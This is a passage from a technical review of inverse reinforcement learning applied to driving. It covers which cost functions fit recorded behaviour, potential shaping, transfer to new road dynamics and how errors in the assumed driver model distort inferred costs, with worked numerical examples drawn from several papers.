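The argument also covers drivers who don't always choose the lowest-cost action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves this for the entropy-regularised model, in which drivers minimise cost but also gain from varying their choices. Shaping shifts the long-run cost of every action in a state by the same amount, −Φ(s). The probability of choosing each action depends only on the differences between these costs, so it doesn't change.

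### All the costs behind one policy

Cao and colleagues prove that, in this model, nothing else is left open if the cost depends only on the state and the action. Let π(a | s) be the driver's policy, with the dynamics, the discount factor and the drivers' noise level all known. With the noise level set to 1, the compatible costs are exactly those of the form

c(s, a) = −ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

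where V can be any function of the state. Each choice of V gives one cost, and V is then the long-run cost from each state, including the gain from varied choices. Any two compatible costs differ by a shaping term averaged over the possible next states. Kang credits the same result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of consumer and business decisions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where the cost of events that never occur under the driver's policy is open as well.

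The coarse grid for a single car had 160,000 states with ten actions in each, so there are 1.6 million costs to find. The ten action probabilities in a state must sum to 1, so they give only nine independent numbers. This leaves one number per state, or 160,000 in total, that more driving on the same roads cannot determine.

Setting V to zero gives c(s, a) = −ln π(a | s). An engineer could therefore copy the driver's policy by behaviour cloning, take the negative logarithm of its action probabilities, and have a cost that fits the data as well as any other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* builds its method on this solution. The solution also weakens the main argument for inferring a cost, which is that a cost carries over to new places. With data from a single environment, anything a fitted cost adds to a copied policy comes from the assumptions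 used to fit it.

A short list of features is one such assumption, and it can be enough. If the only features are being close and braking, no weights produce the manoeuvre cost, because closing in involves neither feature but would need a cost of 9. The linear costs fitted to highway traffic avoid much of the ambiguity this way. A neural network that receives the state and the action could represent either cost.

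### Same car, same roads

If the car and the roads stay the same, it doesn't matter which of the compatible costs a planner uses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that any two policies differ in value by the same amount under all of these costs. They therefore all rank policies correctly, which is the stricter of Skalse and Abate's two standards.

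Modeling the driver as noisy makes it possible to infer how suboptimal policies rank. If the driver never erred, the recordings would show which action is best but not by how much, so they would determine the set of optimal policies but not the ranking of the others.

The planner must also look as far ahead as the driver did. If it stops after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and it differs between trajectories that end in different places. In the example, a planner that adds up fewer than four steps of the proximity cost stays close to the car in front, because three steps there cost 2.71 and dropping back costs 3. A planner using the manoeuvre cost drops back even with a short horizon, because the potential already accounts for what comes later. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly assume a short-sighted driver. When such a method is fitted to five-second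 stretches of traffic, the weights probably reflect some of what drivers expected to happen afterwards.

The scale of the learned cost starts to matter when an engineer adds a hand-written penalty to it. In the earlier collision scene, a penalty of 50 made the planner stop once the risk exceeded 1.4 per cent. If the learned weights were twice as large, the planner would accept a risk of up to 2.8 per cent. Fitting the cost to more consistent drivers produces larger weights, so the car would become less cautious unless the engineer also raised the penalty.

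### A wet road

Suppose an attempt to drop back on a wet road works only half the time, and the car otherwise stays close. Under the proximity cost, the best plan for a car that is already well back is still to stay there, which has a cost of zero.

Under the manoeuvre cost, each attempt to drop back still has a cost of −7, even if it fails. A planner can now close in at a cost of 9, receive −7 for each of the several braking attempts needed to drop back, and then close in again. Starting from well back, the total cost is −9.3, which is lower than the cost of staying there. The planner therefore drives up behind the other car in order to brake. The same behaviour has a cost of 18.6 under the proximity cost.

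A shaping term would still cancel on the wet road if the cost depended on where the car actually ended up. A failed attempt to brake would then cost 3 + 9 − 10 = 2 instead of −7. But the dry-road recordings contain no failed attempts, and a cost defined only on states and actions has the dry-road outcome built in. A heavily loaded van would cause the same problem, because the same pedal pressure slows it less.

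Skalse and colleagues prove that when the cost may depend on the next state, fitting the recordings gives no guarantee about the inferred cost where the dynamics have changed. For any target cost, there is a cost function that fits the original behaviour perfectly and whose expected value equals the target wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. The theorem concerns the worst cost function that fits the data. A fitting method might well find a better one, but the data do not favour it.

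### Assumptions that narrow the choice

If the cost depends only on the state, shaping in the two-position example must add the same amount to staying close and to dropping back, which is possible only if both positions have the same potential. More generally, when each action has only one possible outcome, any two states a driver could choose between in a single step must have the same potential. Cao and colleagues show that if a chain of such choices links all the states, the cost is fixed up to a constant. When outcomes are random, the simple version of their result requires at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states. Driving rarely meets this condition, because a driver has only a few options and the surrounding cars may respond in hundreds of ways.

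This assumption would exclude the proximity cost, because braking is an action. Phan-Minh and colleagues partly solve this problem by including the car's acceleration in the state.

Adversarial IRL is designed to separate the cost from the potential during training, and it relies on the same assumption. Kang shows that the separation works only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably linked and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. The classifier itself recovers only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, and recovering the cost from these depends on the four conditions. Fu and colleagues did observe transfer in simulated control tasks, but three of the conditions are doubtful on a public road.

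Economists usually fix the cost of one reference action in every state. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, the reference is replacing the engine, whose price is known. Writing a₀ for the reference action and g(s) for its known cost, the formula for compatible costs becomes

V(s) = g(s) + ln π(a₀ | s) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′).

V is the only unknown in this equation, which has a single solution. Substituting V back gives the cost of every other action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises this from one reference action to a known weighted average over actions, which helps if drivers seldom take any single action that could serve as the reference.

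For a car, the natural reference action is to carry on as before, with its cost set to zero. In the two-position example, staying put then costs zero both when the car is well back and when it is close. The only compatible cost with this property is the manoeuvre cost, which fails on the wet road. Kang stresses that choosing a reference action is a normalisation and doesn't restrict which behaviour the model can explain. For the same reason, a bad choice of reference can't be detected from the data. Any reference will do if the inferred cost is used only on the same roads, but using it on different roads requires the reference's assumed cost to be true. Zero cost at every distance isn't true here, because the risk of carrying on at a steady speed depends on the distance.

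A designer who can't tell which of the compatible costs is correct can take the whole set into account when choosing a policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes three ways to choose a policy. Most methods pick one cost from the set, which may be the wrong one. A more cautious method minimises regret under the worst-case cost, but this is hard to compute and can be too conservative. The third minimises average regret across the set, which only requires planning with the average cost.

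An average over the compatible rewards depends on how they are weighted. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. They instead limit the long-run values and the advantages of actions, so that every policy has an equally large set of compatible rewards. For a driver in the entropy-regularised model, the centre of this set, which they call the reward centroid, is ln π(a | s), up to scale and a constant. For a driver who always acts optimally, it is 1 for the action the driver takes in a visited state and 0 for the others.

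The central cost is thus again the logarithm of the copied policy. Lazzati and Metelli tested it in a ten-by-ten grid world after reversing the direction in which each arrow action moved the agent. The resulting policies mostly repeated the expert's actions, as their formula predicts. On a wet road, a planner using this cost would tend to press the brake as hard as drivers did on a dry one, and the car would take longer to stop.

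Another option is to choose a simple reward from those that fit the driving. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, write the compatible rewards as the solutions of a set of linear equations. They then search for the reward that changes least often over time, which they can find exactly in polynomial time, or for one built from few features. Simplicity is a reasonable guess about a driver's goals, but more complicated rewards fit the recordings equally well.

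### The same driver under different dynamics

Observing drivers with the same preferences under different dynamics gives better evidence. Wet-road recordings would distinguish between the two costs, because a driver with the manoeuvre cost would repeatedly close in, while one with the proximity cost would stay back.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments identify the cost up to a constant if their dynamics or discount factors differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are too alike if a potential in one and a different potential in the other can change the cost in exactly the same way. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a test for this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, they place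 the two environments' matrices I − γT side by side, where T contains the transition probabilities, and then stack the results for all actions. With n states, the cost is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the dry and wet roads in the example, the stacked matrix is four-by-four and has rank 3, so the two roads together identify the cost up to a constant.

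The rank is very sensitive to small errors in the transition probabilities, which have to be estimated for real roads. Rolland and colleagues provide a version of the test for approximate matrices. Cao and colleagues add that even if the rank is high enough, the inferred cost function may be unstable if the two environments are nearly alike. For example, comparing driving on a dry road and a slightly damp one would probably do little to narrow down the cost function.

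The method also assumes that drivers have the same cost function in both environments. But drivers may dislike being close to other cars more when it rains, for reasons besides the longer braking distance. Their cost function would then be different on wet roads, and combining the two sets of recordings could produce the wrong cost function for both.

Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments a driver is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if part of the state, such as the weather or a traffic light on a fixed timer, evolves independently of the driver's actions and the rest of the state. Recordings can't show how much a driver dislikes rain itself, because the driver can't affect whether it rains. This ambiguity doesn't affect planning, because a cost that depends only on the weather adds the same amount to every option. Rolland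 and colleagues also give a separate, weaker condition under which demonstrations from two environments are enough to act optimally in a third, even if the cost remains partly unknown.

### Choosing which dynamics to record

Demonstrations are expensive to record, so it matters which conditions the driver is recorded in. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose from a fixed list of possible dynamics. It requests a demonstration under one of them, refits a linear reward and chooses again.

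The algorithm chooses dynamics based on how strongly the optimal policy responds to a small change in the weights. If a change in some direction would greatly alter the driver's behaviour, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the weights in that direction. If it wouldn't alter the behaviour at all, as with a shaping term, no number of demonstrations under those dynamics will help. Villin and colleagues measure this response with the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal value and sum these matrices over all the demonstrations so far. After a warm-up that cycles through the list of dynamics, the algorithm picks the dynamics that would add most to this sum in the directions where the weights are least well estimated.

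After the warm-up, the worst regret over the listed dynamics provably falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are on the list. For dynamics outside the list, the bound has a second term, which reflects directions that matter under those dynamics but that none of the listed ones reveal. More demonstrations don't reduce this term. It might be large for ice, for example, if the list contains only dry roads with different speed limits.

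The first experiments used randomly generated environments with 20 states, five actions and ten possible dynamics. The table gives the worst regret over 1,000 unseen dynamics after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. Rewards transferred poorly between every pair of dynamics in the evenly diverse lists, while some pairs in the unevenly diverse lists were much more alike than others.

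| Method | Evenly diverse list | Unevenly diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each dynamics in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL from one fixed dynamics | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behaviour cloning from one fixed dynamics | 15.1 | 20.0 |

Most of the gain on the evenly diverse lists came from using several dynamics. Choosing them actively added little there, but helped more when some of the dynamics were redundant. The last two rows are relevant to whether IRL is worth using. With demonstrations from only one environment, the inferred reward transferred worse than the copied policy, even though the planner could optimise the reward again for each new environment.

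In a second experiment with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The chosen mazes often had walls blocking every goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good. The driving equivalent might be an empty road or a queue with no exit, which engineers collecting interesting traffic scenes would tend to leave out.

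Villin and colleagues mention driving simulators as a natural use, since changing the simulated road surface takes almost no effort compared with getting a human driver's time, but they have not tried it. Their largest environment has 49 states, the simulated expert follows the assumed model exactly, and each refit requires solving a planning problem for every set of dynamics used so far.

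## How wrong does the cost become if the model of the driver is wrong?

Unlike the simulated expert of Villin and colleagues, real drivers don't follow the assumed behavioural model exactly. This model describes how a driver's cost function produces the driver's actions, and IRL uses it to infer the cost function from the actions. If the model leaves out a kind of mistake, IRL treats that mistake as a preference.

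More recordings don't correct a wrong model of how the driver behaves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes this behavioural misspecification from statistical misspecification, in which the chosen class of functions can't represent the driver's policy or its long-run values. A larger network may fix statistical misspecification. When the behavioural model is wrong, the fitted reward is still well defined, but it may not be the driver's own.

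### The usual models, and how drivers depart from them

Three behavioural models are common. The simplest is optimality, under which the driver always takes an action with the lowest expected total cost. Boltzmann rationality makes the driver noisily optimal:

π(a | s) = exp(−βQ(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(−βQ(s, a′)).

Here Q(s, a) is the lowest expected total cost after taking action a in state s, and a driver with a higher β chooses low-cost actions more reliably. The maximum causal entropy model is the entropy-regularised model from the previous section, with a weight α on the entropy. For a single choice, the two noisy models are the same when β = 1/α, and when β = 1 they are also the same as the maximum-entropy model in the three-manoeuvre example.

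Both noisy models treat mistakes as random and high-cost mistakes as rare. But many human mistakes are systematic. They bias behavior in the same direction every time, so they don't average out over a large dataset.

A method that ignores a driver's short-sightedness can greatly underestimate how much the driver dislikes being close to the car in front. In the two-position example, being close costs 1 per step and braking to drop back costs another 2. A driver with a discount factor of 0.6 stays close, because the expected total cost of doing so is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, compared with 3 for dropping back. A method that assumes optimal driving with a discount factor of 0.9 would infer from this that being close costs at most 0.22 per step, less than a quarter of the true cost.

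Drivers can also misjudge the outcomes of their actions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, model overconfidence by raising each outcome's probability to a power and rescaling. With a power of 2, a driver whose overtaking manoeuvres succeed 80 per cent of the time acts as if they succeeded 94 per cent of the time. If a failed attempt costs 10, the true expected cost is 2, but the driver acts as if it were about 0.6. A method that assumes the driver uses the correct 80 per cent then estimates the cost of failure at 2.9 instead of 10.

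Inattention has a similar effect. Suppose that half of the 20 per cent who held their speed in the three-manoeuvre example hadn't noticed the slower car. The attentive drivers then split 70 to 10 to 10, and fitting the model to them alone gives weights of 1.17 on discomfort and 1.56 on closeness. The fit to everyone gave 1.03 and 1.14, which understates the dislike of closeness by more than a quarter because drivers who didn't notice the car are counted as drivers who didn't mind getting close to it.

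In all three cases the inferred cost gives danger a lower penalty than the driver does. The error can also go the other way, since a nervous driver who overestimates the chance of a crash will seem to dislike crashes more than they do.

### When a nearly correct model is good enough

Hong and colleagues ask whether a small error in the behavioural model guarantees a small error in the inferred reward. They write the reward in terms of parameters θ, such as weights, and fit these by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. For the error in the behavioural model, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the driver's real policy π* and the assumed policy π̃:

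D(s) = Σₐ π*(a | s) ln [π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s)].

The divergence between the two policies is zero when they agree. In the inattention example, the drivers split 70, 20 and 10 per cent, while the noisily optimal model with the attentive drivers' weights predicts 78, 11 and 11 per cent, which gives a divergence of 0.033.

Their first theorem shows that even a very small error in the assumed model of the demonstrator can lead to a large error in the inferred parameters. It holds for any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model, any dataset and any tolerance, however small. There is always a demonstrator who stays within that tolerance of the assumed model, in every state and for every value of the parameters, and for whom each recorded action was the most likely one, but whose parameters the method infers with a squared error more than half the largest squared distance between any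 two permitted sets of parameters.

The proof constructs a demonstrator who, if their parameters have one particular value, strongly prefers actions within tiny intervals around those in the dataset. Otherwise, the demonstrator follows the model. The intervals are so narrow that this preference barely changes the divergence, but it fully explains the recordings, which under the assumed model have to be explained by different parameters. Such a driver would much prefer braking at 1.6000 m/s² to braking at 1.6010 m/s², for no reason connected with driving. Hong and colleagues consider this case possible but unlikely, which seems right.

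Their positive theorem rules out such habits by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the log-probability of any action, seen as a function of the parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least c. The expected error over datasets then satisfies

E ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D(s)],

where θ̃ are the inferred parameters and θ* the true ones. The divergence on the right is an average over the states the driver actually visits, computed at the true parameters only, so the model can be wrong elsewhere without loosening the bound. Because the left side is a squared error, halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

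For a linear cost and a fixed set of options, c is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary least. In the inattention example, c is about 0.17 over the relevant range of weights, and the bound on the squared error is about 0.4, compared with an actual squared error of 0.19. If a feature never varies, like the collision feature in the earlier example, c is zero and the theorem gives no bound, however good the model of the driver is.

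Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary situations. It requires, roughly, that an action that loses appeal as a parameter rises does not regain it later. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. A driver might turn right for the scenic road when in no hurry, go straight on when slightly late, and turn right for the motorway when very late, so the right turn is consistent with both a low and a high weight on time.

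The theorem also defines the true parameters as the unique best fit under the correct behavioural model. It therefore covers only the error from using the wrong model, not sampling error or the ambiguity between costs that fit equally well.

Two corollaries limit the divergence itself for particular mistakes. With |A| actions and rewards of at most R per step, a driver who misjudges the dynamics has a divergence of at most

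2|A|R / (1 − γ)² × Δ,

where Δ is the largest total error in the driver's next-state probabilities. For a driver with discount factor γ* when the method assumes γ̃, the limit is

2|A|R / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)) × |γ̃ − γ*|.

Both limits go to zero as the driver's error does, but they are far too loose for their values to be useful. With ten actions, R = 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the second limit is 1,000, while the divergence of a driver who always does the same thing from one who picks among the ten actions at random is 2.3.

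### Grid worlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues tested whether the reward error stays small in practice, first in three grid worlds of 8 by 4 cells. An agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3, and 30 per cent of its moves went in an unintended direction. The method inferred the goal's value from the agent's behaviour, assuming noisy optimality. The researchers made some agents overconfident in their control, so they headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much safer. They gave others too short a planning horizon, so they settled for the waypoint. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew at most linearly with the divergence.

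In the game Lunar Lander, a player fires thrusters to land a craft on a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated pilots underestimated the power needed to move sideways, and others were still learning to fly. The error again grew more slowly than the divergence.

Finally, ten people played a version with simplified controls. They tended to neglect gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a method that assumes good flying would put the pad in the wrong place. Hong and colleagues pooled the ten players' flights, trained a policy to copy them, and treated it as the true human policy. They then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal flying towards the copied policy. The inferred pad position became more accurate as they did so, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the position.

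These results make the theorem's adversarial demonstrator seem unlikely, but they come from easy tests. Each task had one unknown number, whereas the highway cost of Huang and colleagues had seven fitted weights that can trade off against one another. In the last experiment, the better models were also made by mixing in the true policy. Someone improving a model of drivers doesn't have the true policy, and might correct one bias while leaving another that had been offsetting it.

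### Small errors with no guarantee

Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They treat a behavioural model as a function f from rewards to policies. If the driver follows a different function g, the method receives the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and returns a reward that would produce the same policy under f. They call f robust to g if every reward the method could return is close to R* in STARC distance, which reaches 1 when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

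Each of the two noisy models tolerates a departure from its assumptions if and only if the driver behaves exactly as the model would predict for a slightly different reward. The optimality model is less robust. When the error allowed in the inferred reward is below some threshold, it tolerates no departure, because rewards with the same optimal policies can still rank the other policies differently.

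Using the wrong value of β or α is a common mistake, but however large the error, it changes only the scale of the inferred reward and not how the reward ranks policies. This result applies only when the noise level is constant.

The remaining results are negative. One concerns small changes in the observed policy, which could come from a bias or from estimating the policy from a finite sample. If the behavioural model is continuous, as both noisy models are, no limit on the size of the change, however small, guarantees a STARC distance below 1. The three-manoeuvre example with tiny weights shows why. Weights of 0.01 on both features predict that 33.7 per cent of drivers brake gently, 33.3 per cent hold speed and 33.0 per cent brake hard. Weights of −0.01 predict the same shares in reverse order. The two policies are almost identical, but the costs rank the manoeuvres in opposite orders.

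Skalse and Abate concede that this case is not very worrying by itself, because few agents care so little about anything. But requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't remove the problem, because the part of a large reward that affects behaviour can still be tiny if the rest consists of shaping terms, which don't affect it.

Drivers usually have a clear preference between common manoeuvres. If one driver in 100 switches from gentle braking to holding speed, the fitted weights change only from (1.03, 1.14) to (1.01, 1.10). The inferred costs of rare actions are more sensitive to small changes in behaviour, because the model infers cost differences from ratios of probabilities. If inattention raises the share of a dangerous manoeuvre from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, also a change of one percentage point, its inferred cost relative to the alternatives falls by about 2.4, which is more than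 the whole cost of braking gently.

### What a wrong discount factor leaves behind

Skalse and Abate also prove that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, no model that ignores potential shaping can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. The result covers all three common models and holds whenever the driver's actions affect what happens next.

Suppose a method assumes the discount factor γ₁. It can't distinguish a cost from the same cost with shaping terms γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) added, because these cancel along every path. Now suppose that the right discount factor for judging the result is γ₂. The added terms sum to

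Σₜ γ₂ᵗ [γ₁Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) Σₜ γ₂ᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁).

Each potential now appears once with a factor of γ₁ and once with a factor of γ₂, so the two do not fully cancel. The first term on the right is the same for every path from s₀, so it does not change how those paths compare. The second depends on where the car goes. It is small when γ₁ and γ₂ are nearly equal, unless Φ is large, and the recordings do not limit the size of Φ.

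In the two-position example, take γ₁ = 0.9 and give being close a potential of −100.

| Choice | Proximity cost | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|
| Well back, stay there | 0 | 0 |
| Well back, close in | 0 | −90 |
| Close, stay there | 1 | 11 |
| Close, drop back | 3 | 103 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, staying close permanently costs 110 under the shaped cost and dropping back costs 103, so dropping back is better by 7, as it is under the proximity cost. At 0.89, staying close costs only 100 under the shaped cost and becomes the better choice. Dropping back is still better under the proximity cost, where it costs 3 and staying close costs 9.1. Under the shaped cost, a car that starts well back can also close in and stay there for a total of −90 + 0.89 × 100 = −1, which is less than the cost of keeping its distance. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.899, a potential of −1,000 would cause the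 same reversal.

With large enough potentials, the leftover term dominates everything else, and changing its sign nearly reverses the ranking of policies. Two costs that fit the recordings equally well can then have a STARC distance of almost 1. No learned cost can be much closer than 0.5 to both, which explains the figure in the theorem.

Wrong dynamics cause the same kind of problem when costs depend on the outcome, as in the earlier junction example. If the method assumes that oncoming cars yield 90 per cent of the time, a cost of 91 if the car yields and −809 if it doesn't fits as well as a flat cost of 1. If the true figure is 91 per cent, the first cost averages 10, not 1. Skalse and Abate construct two rewards for a grid world that both favour moving right when the ground is slippery, but on firm ground one of them favours moving left.

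### Why the two analyses disagree

These theorems and the corollaries of Hong and colleagues can both hold because they concern different questions. They seem to conflict because in the corollaries the error vanishes as the discount factor or dynamics become correct.

| | Hong and colleagues' upper bound | Skalse and Abate's theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Squared distance between parameters | How differently the rewards rank policies |
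| Rewards that fit the data | Exactly one | Usually many |
| Case considered | Average over datasets | Worst pair of rewards |
| Rewards allowed | Bounded, with log-concave behaviour | Any reward, for a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics |

The earlier comparison of measures showed that the distance between parameters poorly predicts how rewards rank policies, so Skalse and Abate's measure is better for a planner. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist, and explain that they avoided measuring performance because some test environment can always amplify a small difference between rewards.

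The discount example suggests that ambiguity interacts with errors in the driver model. The shaping term was harmless as long as the discount factor was right, but a small error in the discount factor made it matter. Hong and colleagues' analysis can't detect this interaction because they treat ambiguity as a separate subject and assume a unique answer. Skalse and Abate are right to object that most real problems violate that assumption.

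Their own theorems err towards pessimism instead, because one absurd pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. A method that penalises large weights would not return a potential of −100 when zero fits equally well, and no engineer would accept a cost that gives the car a reward of 809 whenever an oncoming driver fails to yield. But the theorems do show that the recordings and the behavioural model don't rule out such costs. Some other constraint has to, and it is hard to say what that is when the cost is a neural network that takes in the state and the action.

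### How far a short list of features helps

Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the permitted rewards might avoid some of their negative results. Driving planners with linear costs already restrict them. A feature list containing only closeness and braking excludes the shaped cost in the table, just as it excluded the manoeuvre cost.

A wrong discount factor still distorts the weights, but by a limited amount. Suppose drivers in the two-position example choose once, noisily, between staying close for good and dropping back for good. The braking weight is known to be 2, and the weight w on being close is unknown. Staying costs w/(1 − γ) and dropping back costs w + 2, so the difference is wγ/(1 − γ) − 2. The drivers' choices determine this difference, so a method that uses the wrong γ infers a wrong w that gives the same difference.

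| Assumed discount factor (true value 0.9) | Inferred weight on being close (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |

The error now shrinks to zero as the assumption improves, as Hong and colleagues' analysis would suggest, but it is still large for discount factors an engineer might easily choose. Skalse and Abate point out that even researchers who study how people discount the future produce a fairly wide range of estimates.

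If the planner uses the same wrong discount factor, the errors in the discount factor and the inferred weight cancel in the scene that produced the data, but not elsewhere. Suppose the car in front will turn off after five steps. At the true weight and discount factor, staying close costs 4.1 and dropping back costs 3. With an assumed factor of 0.95 and the matching weight of 0.47, the costs are 2.1 and 2.5, so the planner stays close when the driver would rather drop back.

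A short feature list doesn't always exclude shaping terms either. Let the potential be the car's speed v and a be its change in speed over one step. The shaping term is then γ(v + a) − v = γa − (1 − γ)v, which is a linear combination of speed and signed acceleration. A cost with both features can contain any multiple of this term. Distance to the car in front and its rate of change are another such pair. Huang and colleagues' highway cost avoids the problem with speed and acceleration by using the size of the acceleration without its sign. An engineer can check a feature list for such combinations before collecting any data.

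Villin and colleagues study rewards that are linear in known features, with demonstrations under several dynamics. They find that their guarantees still hold when the expert departs from the assumed model, with extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. The general theorems rule out this kind of gradual loss, and the result depends on the true reward being linear in those features. Skalse and Abate likewise require, for any restriction on the rewards, that the true reward be among those allowed. A short list of features therefore reduces the risk from a wrong driver model but adds the risk of omitting something drivers care about.

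### Can recordings reveal the behavioural model?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone isn't enough to learn a driver's biases together with the cost. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into actions. For any policy and any reward, some p produces that policy from that reward, because p could be a procedure that produces the policy whatever the reward. Observing the whole policy therefore places no restriction on the reward.

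A driver who follows too closely may dislike being close but misjudge the distance, or may enjoy being close and judge the distance perfectly. The driver may also have the opposite of the preferences in the second case and reliably choose the worst available action. The driving is identical in all three cases. Observing the driver in more environments resolves many of the ambiguities in the previous section, but it may not resolve this one, because the driver's bias can change with the environment.

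If nothing restricts the reward, the harm can be severe. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy a machine follows, there is some reward under which the policy's regret is at least half the maximum possible.

Scientists usually deal with such freedom by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that explains a policy has to contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three degenerate pairs come close to that limit:

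- a person who wants nothing and simply follows the policy
- a person whose reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and who maximises the immediate reward
- a person with the negative of that reward who minimises it.

A realistic account, with real preferences and real human biases, takes more information to describe. Reversing the sign of both its parts gives a pair that is about as simple but has exactly the wrong preferences. The argument depends on the programming language being reasonable, which nobody knows how to define precisely, but it would fail only for a contrived language.

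Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, because observation can't supply them. Some of these are uncontroversial for driving, such as the assumption that a driver who hits a parked car didn't want to. It is less clear whether a driver who keeps a one-second gap on the motorway is making a mistake or expressing a preference, and the inferred weight on closeness depends on the answer.

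Another approach is to use data with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards researchers know or can label, which they can then use to fit a behavioural model or to learn the mapping from behaviour to reward directly. For drivers, this might mean paying volunteers by a stated formula on a test track or in a simulator, and measuring how far their driving falls short of the best possible under that formula. This would help only if the biases measured there carried over to the road, where the stakes and the driver's attention are different.

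### Learning from several imperfect drivers

A researcher who knows roughly how good each driver is doesn't need a full model of the drivers' mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) consider one optimal expert and several weaker ones, each known to perform at most a given amount ξ worse than the optimal one. Their example is a racing team with professionals, test drivers and newcomers.

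Weaker drivers add information that the best driver can't provide. If the professional always takes line A through a corner, the recordings show that A is at least as good as B but not by how much. If a test driver takes line B and loses at most ξ, then B can't be worse than A by more than ξ. Poiani and colleagues show that a weaker expert narrows the set of possible rewards most when it behaves very differently from the best one but does nearly as well. These limits apply only to actions that the weaker expert takes and the best one doesn't, so they give no information about a manoeuvre that nobody tries.

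In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. For each demonstrator, they find every reward under which that person's loss stays within a declared limit, then keep only the rewards that satisfy all the limits. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If the demonstrators together cover enough of the task, the set can shrink until the best policy for the task is optimal under every remaining reward, even though no demonstrator follows that policy.

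The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. The table shows how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps, where lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Declared limits | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1, knowing one portal | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20, each knowing a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |

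Maximum-entropy IRL hardly improved because it assigns high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and 19 of the 20 walked past any given portal. When later demonstrators knew more portals than earlier ones, and the last knew all 20, it improved from 0.594 to 0.330, while the method with declared limits improved from 0.428 to 0.002. Similarly, if most drivers follow too closely in fog, fitting data from more of them by maximum likelihood will only strengthen the inference that they like doing so.

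The limits are hard to set because one that is too low may exclude the true reward, and one that is too high excludes very little. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, starting loose and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. For ordinary drivers, someone would have to judge how much worse than ideal their driving is before knowing the cost that defines ideal.

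### Drivers who differ from one another

A single cost misrepresents drivers who want different things, even if each driver is noisily optimal. Suppose the drivers in the three-manoeuvre example form two equal groups. Gentle braking, holding speed and hard braking make up 90, 5 and 5 per cent of the first group's choices, and 50, 35 and 15 per cent of the second's. Together, the groups produce the original 70, 20 and 10 per cent.

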